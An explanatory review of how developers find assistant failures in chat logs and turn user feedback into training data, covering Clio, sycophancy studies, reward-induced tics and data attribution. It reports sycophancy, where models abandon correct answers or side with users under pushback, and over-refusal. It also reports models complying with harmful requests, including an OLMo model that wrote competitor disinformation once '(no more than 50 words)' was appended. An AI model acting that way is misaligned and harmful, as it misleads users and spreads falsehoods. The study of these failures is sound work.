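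An accuracy of 64% could be useful over millions of conversations, but it is too low to identify individual failures. The workers also had to rate every answer, so they may have read more carefully than ordinary users do. People on phones don't use a mouse, so a developer who relied on this signal would get data mostly from desktop users. The recordings also share the main weakness of ratings. They predict which answer a person prefers, and a flattering answer may hold a reader's attention as well as a correct one.

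### Automatic classifiers

Developers can use a language model as a classifier to find failures without relying on users to rate responses or complain. They sample conversations, have the model answer a question about each one, such as whether the assistant abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user, and count the answers. But this method finds only failures that the question describes and the model can recognise.

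Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the second limit. They had a model plant errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition that limits a database deletion to inactive accounts, so that it deletes every user. Gemini 3 Flash then revised each answer twice, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. In 205 cases, only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error. When a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions in these cases, it preferred the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. The figure rose to 80.9% for revisions by a small model, which had missed many easier errors. Errors that a strong model misses are therefore also hard for an automatic judge to detect, and a user's complaint adds most in these cases.

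In real conversations, the judge preferred the corrected answer even less often, in 34% of such cases for Gemini 3 Flash. That figure is less reliable because the automatic check for whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human annotators on these conversations.

Some failures also develop gradually. In a 2026 follow-up to its work on users in distress, OpenAI noted that signs of risk can be spread across several messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. A classifier that processes one message at a time may miss them.

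### How Clio works

A classifier question has to come from somewhere, and Clio is meant to help analysts find failures they had not thought of. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it as a tool for studying conversations in bulk without having people read them. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
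2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and an algorithm groups the neighbours.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details. Another check removes any summary that still contains them.
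5. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad headings such as writing assistance down to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It recovered the correct category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. They estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that Clio can leak private information despite its multiple privacy protections, and that these protections carry no formal guarantee.

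Clio can also expose errors in safety classifiers. For each group of conversations, Anthropic compared how often its safety classifiers flagged them with a separate model's rating of how concerning the group was. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Because Clio reports patterns shared by many conversations, it cannot find a single extreme case, and an empty result doesn't prove that a failure is absent. In August 2026, after outside researchers had used the tool, Anthropic also warned that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on public chat data, but some that worked well there failed on Claude's traffic.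 Anthropic also left business and API customers out of the researchers' samples, so the results describe individual consumers.

### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) follows one failure from discovery to a new model. The researchers sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from distinct users, which stopped heavy users from dominating the results. A classifier then picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. Health made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

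A second classifier looked for sycophancy by checking whether Claude would disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, it often agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

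Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. The published percentages imply about 1,100, a third of all sycophantic conversations. Spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy, but it must have made up less than 8% of guidance conversations, or it would have had more sycophantic conversations than relationships did.

The researchers then looked for what triggered the behaviour. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Across all guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that pushback, combined with having only one side of the story, makes it harder for a model trained to be helpful and empathetic to stay neutral.

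More frequent pushback explains little of the gap by itself. If pushback raised the sycophancy rate from 9% to 18% in every domain, raising the share of conversations with pushback from 15% to 21% would add only about half a percentage point. Pushback may increase sycophancy more in relationship conversations than elsewhere, or one-sided stories may cause sycophancy even when the user never objects.

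To build the training data, the researchers identified how users pushed back, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They wrote these patterns into synthetic relationship scenarios. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of the model graded how well the responses followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Grading sampled responses is closer to preference training than to the supervised fine-tuning in PALMS.

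The situations came from the logs, but the training examples were new. Anthropic had done something similar for over-refusal. Willison quotes its staff explaining that they looked at the topics on which Claude refused too much, then hired people to write data on those topics and generated more, instead of training on the conversations.

To test a new model for sycophancy, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as if the model had written the earlier replies, then graded how it continued. This test is hard because models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 replied that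 the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6. Its rate of sycophancy also fell in the other domains, although the new scenarios were only about relationships. Anthropic cautions that many things change between model generations and that it cannot say how much the new data contributed, because it has no counterfactual, which would be a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the same way but without the relationship scenarios.

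The test conversations are another reason for doubt, because they came from people who use the feedback button and so reflect that group's biases. If some of these conversations were failures by Opus 4.6, the test was also biased against that model, because it had already failed on those cases and its successor had not. Automatic graders produced the scores, and the researchers checked a small subset by hand.

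### OpenAI's work on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to reduce a failure that is much rarer and harder to judge, responding poorly to people who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that OpenAI first wrote a detailed guide for each area, describing the warning signs and good and bad replies. The guide on attachment, for instance, separates healthy use from attachment that comes at the expense of other people, work or the user's wellbeing. When a user expresses a delusion, the model should show empathy without confirming the belief.

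More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the models' replies, and advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared over 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones.

| Area | Users affected in a given week | Fall in undesired replies in live traffic, against the August GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies on hard cases, against GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
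|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% |

The last two columns use different conversations and different older models, so the gap between them doesn't show that the automatic measurements were too generous. The live figures count every reply that fell short of the guides, so they combine small lapses with dangerous ones. They may also reflect changes other than retraining, because OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. It attributes the fall in failing replies about suicide and self-harm to both the new safeguards and the improved model.

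The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the replies they rated, so a classifier built to match their judgement has no single correct answer to learn in about a quarter of cases.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a developer must sample 5 million conversations to expect 50 cases:

50 ÷ (1/100,000) = 5,000,000

The number of cases in a sample of that size would also vary by chance, usually between 36 and 64. To have a 95% chance of finding at least 50 cases, the developer would need about 6.2 million conversations. For the same chance of finding at least one, it would need about 300,000.

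Computing costs are manageable. At the price Tamkin and colleagues gave for Clio, processing 5 million conversations would cost about $2,400. False alarms are harder to deal with. If a classifier catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations, it would find 45 of the 50 failures in the sample of 5 million and raise about 50,000 false alarms. A reviewer would have to read roughly 1,100 flagged conversations for each real failure found.

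OpenAI compares this with screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The next table applies the same hypothetical classifier to failures that occur at different rates. In every row, it catches 45 of the 50 failures.

| Failure | Frequency | Conversations needed to expect 50 cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in personal guidance (Anthropic) | 0.53% of all conversations | 9,400 | 94 |
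| Severe potential to distort beliefs (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.076% | 66,000 | 660 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.001% | 5,000,000 | 50,000 |

For half of the flags to be correct in the last row, the classifier could wrongly flag only about nine conversations in a million.

Developers can remove many of the false alarms by using two classifiers in sequence. Sharma and colleagues screened 1.5 million conversations with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave those that passed to the larger Claude Opus 4.5 for grading. The first stage kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems, and the rest never reached the larger model. In the example above, a second classifier with the same error rates would reduce the 50,000 false alarms to 500 and keep about 40 of the real failures, few enough for a person to read them all. But this assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes.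 If both mistake horror stories for real threats, for example, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

Searching the topics where failures are most common also helps. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe problems in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those on software. If a failure is ten times as common in one topic as in another, finding it there takes a tenth as many conversations, but the results describe only that topic.

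The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell whether a patch has worked. If a patch halved the rate of the one-in-100,000 failure, the single classifier's flags in a new sample of 5 million would fall from about 50,045 to 50,022, but chance alone typically moves such a count by more than 200. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen as likely to produce bad replies. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, automatic graders found that compliance with its guide rose from 27% to 92%. The company warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

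## How does a logged complaint become a training example?

Suppose a building manager asks a chatbot for a newsletter notice of no more than 50 words about a lift closure, and includes an engineer's note giving the dates as 3 to 7 May. The chatbot writes 90 words and gives the dates as 3 to 17 May. The manager replies that the second date should be the 7th, the notice is far too long, it could open with an apology, and a friend needs a name for a cat.

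The log now holds a request, a failed response and the user's reply, but supervised fine-tuning needs a good response to the request. Developers can supply one in four ways.

| Conversion | What the model trains on | Source of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | The request and a new notice | A model that has read the manager's reply |
| User edit | The request and the manager's corrected version of the notice | The manager |
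| Response pair | The request, a better notice and the failed one | A model or the manager |
| Self-distillation | The request and the failed notice, with new target probabilities for its tokens | The same model, after reading the reply |

None of the rows include the complaint in the prompt. The next manager who asks for a notice won't have complained yet, so the model has to learn to write it correctly without that hint.

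Training a model on the failed response would teach it to repeat the failure. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the chatbot responses in about 14,000 real conversations. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of the responses came from older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

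### Finding the feedback in public logs

Academic researchers rely heavily on two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains logs from people who shared them in exchange for free access to GPT models, which most used for everyday tasks. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and rank the answers. Its conversations are shorter than WildChat's and contain more odd or ill-defined requests, because visitors come to test the models.

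Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined both. They used a scheme from earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, which separates praise from four kinds of negative feedback:

- The user rephrases the request.
- The user points out that the response is wrong.
- The user points out an error and explains how to correct it.
- The user asks for information that the response left out.

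Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The user's second message contained feedback in 58% of the LMSYS conversations and 88% of the WildChat ones. Nearly all the feedback in later messages was negative.

Automatic detection worked badly. GPT-4o-mini was given whole conversations and asked to label each message. It was right 41.6% of the time about whether a message contained feedback, 55.4% of the time when choosing between praise, complaint and neither, and 49.0% of the time with all six labels. It found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The three accuracy figures can't all describe the same set of predictions, because a message correctly labelled as a complaint is also correctly labelled as feedback, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. They are therefore better evidence that detection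 was poor than of how poor it was. GPT-4o-mini is also much weaker than current models.

### Why praise is risky training data

A dataset of praised responses would include some that developers most want to prevent, though it may seem simpler to build. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised responses were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. When they read the examples, they saw that users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request. Many of the praised LMSYS responses came from attempts to get a model past its safety training.

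Polite users can also make failed attempts look successful. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations in which a small model did tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed successful. In some simulations, a separate model judged success from simulated users' reactions. In online shopping tasks, one version of this judge counted polite thanks as success, and three of the five models trained using its judgments collapsed.

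In customer-service tasks, the customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. Although the judge read their reactions correctly, 80% of the training examples were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, models that had trained on more failures tended to end up worse (rank correlation −0.81).

### Rewriting the failed response

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini generate new responses in two ways, either from the request, the failed response and the complaint together, or from the request alone. They then fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of the new responses at a time. They tested the fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are about five times as long on average. The table shows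 the scores after training on WildChat requests.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered afresh | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

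Of the three training sets, the one that used the complaint gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the long ones. The LMSYS data produced the same pattern, except that Mistral gained nothing from the complaints on MT-Bench either. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model's answers to random requests rather than from feedback.

One explanation is that WildBench questions already state what the user wants. A model trained on rewritten responses learns to guess at unstated wishes, which can make it follow explicit instructions less closely. The researchers' comparison of the responses supports this. A reward model scored the responses written using the LMSYS complaints higher 48% of the time when it was given those complaints, but only 19% of the time when it was given just the original request. For example, an apology would improve the lift notice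 for this manager, but nothing in the original request showed that they wanted one.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that feedback is too noisy to be useful. In their tests on real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time when given the complaint and 70% of the time without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. Their work on automatic judges showed that a judge often fails to detect such a fix, so Liu and colleagues' reward model may have scored the rewritten responses too low. This objection has less force against the WildBench scores, which come from new questions that nobody had complained about, so there was no fix for the judge to miss.

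### Using the user's own edit

Users of writing and coding assistants often correct the model's output themselves. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single edit can serve as three kinds of training data. The edited text can be the target for supervised fine-tuning. It can also be paired with the original, on the assumption that the user prefers the edited version. Or the developer can measure how much the user changed and train the model to reduce that amount.

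The best choice depends on how thoroughly people edit. If the manager changes 17 to 7 and leaves the notice at 90 words, supervised fine-tuning will teach the model to write long notices with correct dates. Misra and colleagues prove a bound on this error. However many edits the developer collects, the part that may remain is at most proportional to

(1 − γ) × D

D is the distance between the original model's behaviour and the ideal, and γ is the lowest probability that a user's edit produces the ideal response. With D at 0.4, the product D(1 − γ) is 0.04 if edits nearly always produce the ideal response (γ = 0.9) and 0.36 if they rarely do (γ = 0.1). Training on pairs of original and edited responses avoids this limit, since an edit only has to be better than the original. But it needs logged responses varied enough to show how the alternatives compare.

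The researchers tested this with simulated users who had hidden style preferences. Thorough users edited for all of their preferences, while others edited for only a few at a time. After training Llama 3.1 8B on the logs, the researchers measured how much thorough users still edited its summaries, relative to response length.

| Training method | Logs from thorough users | Logs from partial editors |
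|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Pairs of original and edit | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Supervised fine-tuning worked well with thorough edits and hardly at all with partial ones, as the theory predicts. Combining it with training on pairs worked best for summaries, but training on pairs alone did better for emails when the edits were partial. Someone must also choose how much weight each part of the combined method gets, and a setting that looks good on held-out edits may not be best in use. As an alternative, Misra and colleagues keep several trained models and gradually favour the one whose responses users change least. This approach had the smallest worst-case shortfall across the four settings, but only barely.

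### Pairing the failure with a repair

Most users never edit a chatbot's answers, so someone or something else has to write the better response in each pair. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 for this. GPT-4 also searched WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision or a complaint about a factual error, and found at least one sign in about 12.8% of them. That is far below the 88% that Liu and colleagues found by hand in second messages alone, so the amount of feedback found in a log depends heavily on what counts as feedback and who looks for it.

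GPT-4 then summarised what each user wanted, for example "concise and direct answers", and wrote a new response using that summary as an instruction. It was also instructed to keep the response safe, in case the user had wanted something harmful. Each new response was paired with the original, which was treated as the worse of the two. This produced 20,281 examples.

Training on these examples raised the score of Microsoft's small Phi 3 model on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 24.3% to 34.9%. Shi and colleagues also trained Phi 3 on GPT-4's responses to 20,000 prompts from an existing dataset, with GPT-4 choosing the better of two responses and no user feedback. This raised the score from 24.3% to 32.5%, so about three quarters of the improvement was possible without user feedback, much as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Qwen 2 scored slightly higher on this test when trained on the data without feedback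 (40.6%) than on the data with it (39.4%).

A developer who already has the strongest model has no better one to write corrected responses. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes UNO, a method in which the model corrects its own responses. UNO turns each complaint into short rules. For example, if a user finds the model's news report about a scientific paper too technical and wants more on its social impact, the rules are to write in an accessible news style and to emphasise real-world effects. The model then revises its response to follow the rules, and the original and revised responses form a training pair.

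UNO then groups similar requests and rules. To measure how surprising each group is, it has the model predict the rules from the request alone and compares the predictions with what users actually said. If they are close, UNO trains an adapter on the pairs and keeps it only if the new responses beat the old ones often enough. If they are far apart, the complaints may contain useful information that the model lacks, or they may be nonsense, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two. For these groups, UNO takes a more cautious approach: it trains a separate critic to predict the complaint, and the original model uses that prediction to revise its draft.

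Wang and colleagues tested UNO on MemoryBench, where a simulated user comments on a model's responses and the trained model then answers new requests. On short requests with long answers, UNO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 74.4 to 77.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same repaired responses lowered it to 70.0, and training on the pairs lowered it to 70.4. Without the grouping step, UNO scored only 71.0. The extra drafts and revisions made responses take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average.

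### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method needs no repaired response at all. It is a form of self-distillation called SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), and it compares two sets of probabilities from the same model. One comes from the model as usual, after reading the request x. For the other, the researchers add the user's reply o to the prompt and tell the model that this is a future message to use as a guide. Both versions then process the logged response one token at a time. The training signal for token yᵢ is

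Aᵢ = log [p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

After writing "from 3 to" in the lift notice, the model might give "17" a probability of 0.7 at first and 0.1 once the manager's reply is in its context. The signal is log(0.1/0.7), or −1.95, so training makes "17" less likely. A word such as "lift", which is equally likely with or without the reply, gets a signal of zero. SDPO can therefore penalise the wrong date without changing the rest of the sentence, whereas supervised fine-tuning would raise the probability of every token in the target.

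The model usually learns little from a user reply that is unrelated to its previous response. In one example from the research, a user asks for a friendly email and then asks what 27 times 4 is. The second question barely changes the probability the model assigns to the words of the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

The researchers trained four small models on the original WildFeedback conversations, without GPT-4's repairs. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks in the main comparison, and its AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Trained instead on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations, it reached 50.7%, and its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The improvements from WildFeedback are modest, but no stronger model contributed to them directly. The method depends on the model understanding the complaint.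 Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on the mathematics and coding prompts.

### Splitting a complaint into parts

SDPO treats the manager's reply as a single message. The corrected date, the shorter length and the apology all affect the probabilities together, and training makes all three part of the model's default behaviour. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) introduces SLIFT, a method that separates the three.

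First, the unpatched model splits the reply into single points. Next, it compares each point with the original request and sorts it into one of three groups:

- **Fix:** Every fully valid answer to the request must have this property. The correct date and the 50-word limit belong here.
- **Spec:** The property is compatible with the request, but a valid answer could do without it. The apology is an example.
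- **Null:** The point gives no usable direction for this task, because it is vague, contradictory or about something else, such as the cat.

When the model sorts a point, its input contains only the request and that point. Its instructions include a warning that a user wanting something later doesn't prove the request required it.

SLIFT then trains two LoRA adapters. The Generalist learns the Fix points as default behaviour. Its loss, averaged over the tokens of the logged response and over the training examples, is

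L = D(G ‖ H) + 0.5 × D(G ‖ B)

G, H and B are sets of probabilities for the next token. G comes from the Generalist, which sees only the request and the response so far. H comes from the unpatched model when it also sees the Fix points, and B from the unpatched model without them. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

D(G ‖ H) = sum over all tokens of G(token) × log [G(token) / H(token)]

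It is zero when the two sets are identical. The first term in the loss therefore pulls the Generalist towards what the model would write if it were given the requirements. The second term, which has half the weight, pulls it back towards what the model already writes.

Suppose "7" and "17" are the only candidates for the date. The unpatched model gives "7" a probability of 0.3 without the Fix points and 0.9 with them. The loss is lowest when the Generalist gives "7" a probability of about 0.77, so the patched model learns most of the correction but not all of it. Where the Fix points make no difference, H and B are the same, and both terms of the loss train the Generalist to match the unpatched model.

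The second adapter, the Specialist, handles the Spec points. It reads the request and the Generalist's finished response, then either leaves the response alone or writes a short note on what to change. The Generalist follows the note in one revision. The Specialist's training examples include a refinement only if something visible in the request or response makes it relevant, so the Specialist can learn to suggest an apology in notices about disruption without suggesting one in every notice.

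Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on MemoryBench and on WildFB, a set of real feedback drawn from WildChat. On MemoryBench, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for SDPO. They then removed parts of the method one at a time, using Ministral3-14B. In the next table, the MemoryBench scores come from training on simulated feedback, and the other two columns come from training on WildFB. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

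| Version | MemoryBench average | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched model | 49.8 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Full SLIFT | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| One label for the whole reply | 51.3 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| Labels chosen without seeing the request | 50.7 | 67.3 | 64.0 |
| Fix and Spec points both taught to the Generalist | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| No Specialist | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Specialist never taught to leave a response alone | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

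Training the Generalist on the Spec points gave about the same results as discarding them. They helped only when a separate adapter determined where they applied. That adapter also needs examples of good responses that require no change. Without them, the model followed instructions much less reliably than before the patch. In the full version, the Specialist changed 13% of responses on IFEval and none on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

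The results on real feedback are weaker than those on MemoryBench. When a reward model compared Ministral's responses to held-out WildFB requests with the original responses, SLIFT raised Ministral's win rate by only about one percentage point. One likely reason is that the real complaints were less usable. An automatic annotator rated the feedback as fully usable for 97.0% of the MemoryBench tasks but only 50.4% of the WildFB ones. Simulated users explain what they want more clearly than real people do, so the MemoryBench scores for both UNO and SLIFT probably overstate what a developer would get from real logs.

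### When does one complaint justify a change for everyone?

Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to sort the points made in real feedback, and it classed 19% as requirements, 43% as optional refinements and 38% as giving no usable direction. By that standard, fewer than one in five points should change the model's default behaviour. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' classifier labelled nearly half of complaints as relevant to everyone. The two figures come from different data, and the first counts single points while the second counts whole complaints. The standards also differ. Most people who ask how a vaccine works might welcome an example, so a request for one could count as relevant to everyone. It would still not be a requirement, because an answer without an example can be valid.

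Other methods rely more on statistics. WildFeedback trains on individual users' preferences and relies on what they have in common to outweigh their differences. Shi and colleagues were stricter with their test set. To measure majority preferences, they sorted requests and preferences into 70 groups and kept the ten most typical examples from each. UNO filters complaints by whether the model could have predicted them. This guards against nonsense, but it also keeps the most surprising complaints out of direct training, including any that reveal a failure the model cannot recognise by itself.

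SDPO has no rule of this kind. In a simulation with a single user who liked short, casual summaries, a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's more than 85% of the time after only 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model soon adapted. This is useful in a personal assistant, but when millions of people share a model, whether a change suits them all depends on whose conversations the developer trains it on.

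One complaint about the lift notice is enough because anyone can check it against the request, which includes the engineer's note with the right date and the manager's word limit. The apology needs other evidence, such as many managers asking for one.

Complaints about facts are harder to turn into training examples when the log contains nothing to check them against. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave up most of its correct answers when a user merely objected. If a model like that is given a mistaken objection in hindsight, it will probably favour the user's wrong answer, and SDPO would then train it to give that answer before anyone objects. SLIFT could have the same problem if the model classified the false correction as a requirement. A developer using logs to patch sycophancy would therefore have to verify such corrections independently before training on them.

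## When is it better to remove the cause than to add corrective examples?

Contrast pairs, user edits and rewritten responses add to a model's training but leave the original cause of the failure in place. If that cause is still active, the next model may need the same patch again, so the right remedy depends on where the failure came from.

Sometimes a model behaves in an unwanted way because training rewarded that behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. If the signal scores flattery highly, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o, the developer should correct the signal.

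Sometimes the failure is in the training examples because a person or a model wrote it there. The developer can then delete or change those examples if someone can find them.

Sometimes training never covered the situation. For instance, safety training made up of ordinary chats may include no examples of a model using tools and acting on its own. The developer then has nothing to delete and has to add examples.

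### OpenAI's goblins

One odd verbal habit began with a reward and then entered the training data. In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

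GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and this time the company looked at which conversations they appeared in. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, Nerdy, had a system prompt with instructions to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT, whereas a fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.

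The system prompt explained part of this, but mentions had been rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

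That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It also describes a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's responses, and some of those responses became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

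OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex not to talk about such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

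The evidence that the reward was the cause is strong but circumstantial, because OpenAI does not report training an otherwise identical model without it and gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the fix. Still, either half of the fix would probably not have been enough by itself. The reward would have kept favouring goblins despite new, goblin-free examples, and removing only the reward would have left the goblins already in the fine-tuning data.

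### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

OpenAI could search its data for a word, but most failures have no such keyword. For those, researchers look for training examples whose representations inside the model resemble the failure's.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), a paper from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, did this for a failure noticed in the LMSYS-Chat-1M logs. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the same request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". The version from just before preference training always refused.

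The researchers collected 150 prompts on which only the later version complied. They ran both versions' responses through the earlier model and averaged its activations, the numbers that its layers produce while processing text. Subtracting one average from the other gave the difference between refusing and complying, and the mean over all 150 prompts gave a single direction, v. They then computed a similar difference, d, for each training pair by subtracting the rejected response's activations from the preferred one's. The score of a pair is

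score = (v · d) / (|v| × |d|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. In each of the five highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response went along with a crude or mocking request that the rejected response declined. Nobody intended to teach this behaviour. A pool of 20 models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o graded them and picked the preferred ones.

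Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring of the 378,000 pairs and repeating the preference training reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs, so that the refusal became the preferred response, reduced them by 78% but slightly lowered the model's mathematics score. Swapping combines the two approaches, because it turns faulty examples into corrective ones. Both changes slightly increased over-refusal. The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping all the pairs that involved the four worst of the 20 source models, but that figure is from the most successful of several ways of choosing the four.

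Once the direction was available, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $500 for having GPT-5-mini judge every pair.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Xiao and Aranguri had to know which failure they were looking for. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to find failures before training had produced them. They studied Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models, and ran the search with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

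1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. They grouped about 65,000 features into 814 clusters, for concepts such as refusal or religious texts.
2. They ran every pair through the model as it was before preference training and recorded which features responded to the preferred response and which to the rejected one.
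3. They sorted the pairs into 512 groups with similar content, ignoring which response was the preferred one.
4. For each concept in each group, they measured how much more often it appeared in preferred responses than in rejected ones, then subtracted the same figure for the rest of the dataset.
5. They discarded results that changed direction between two halves of the data, ranked the rest and read the examples behind them.

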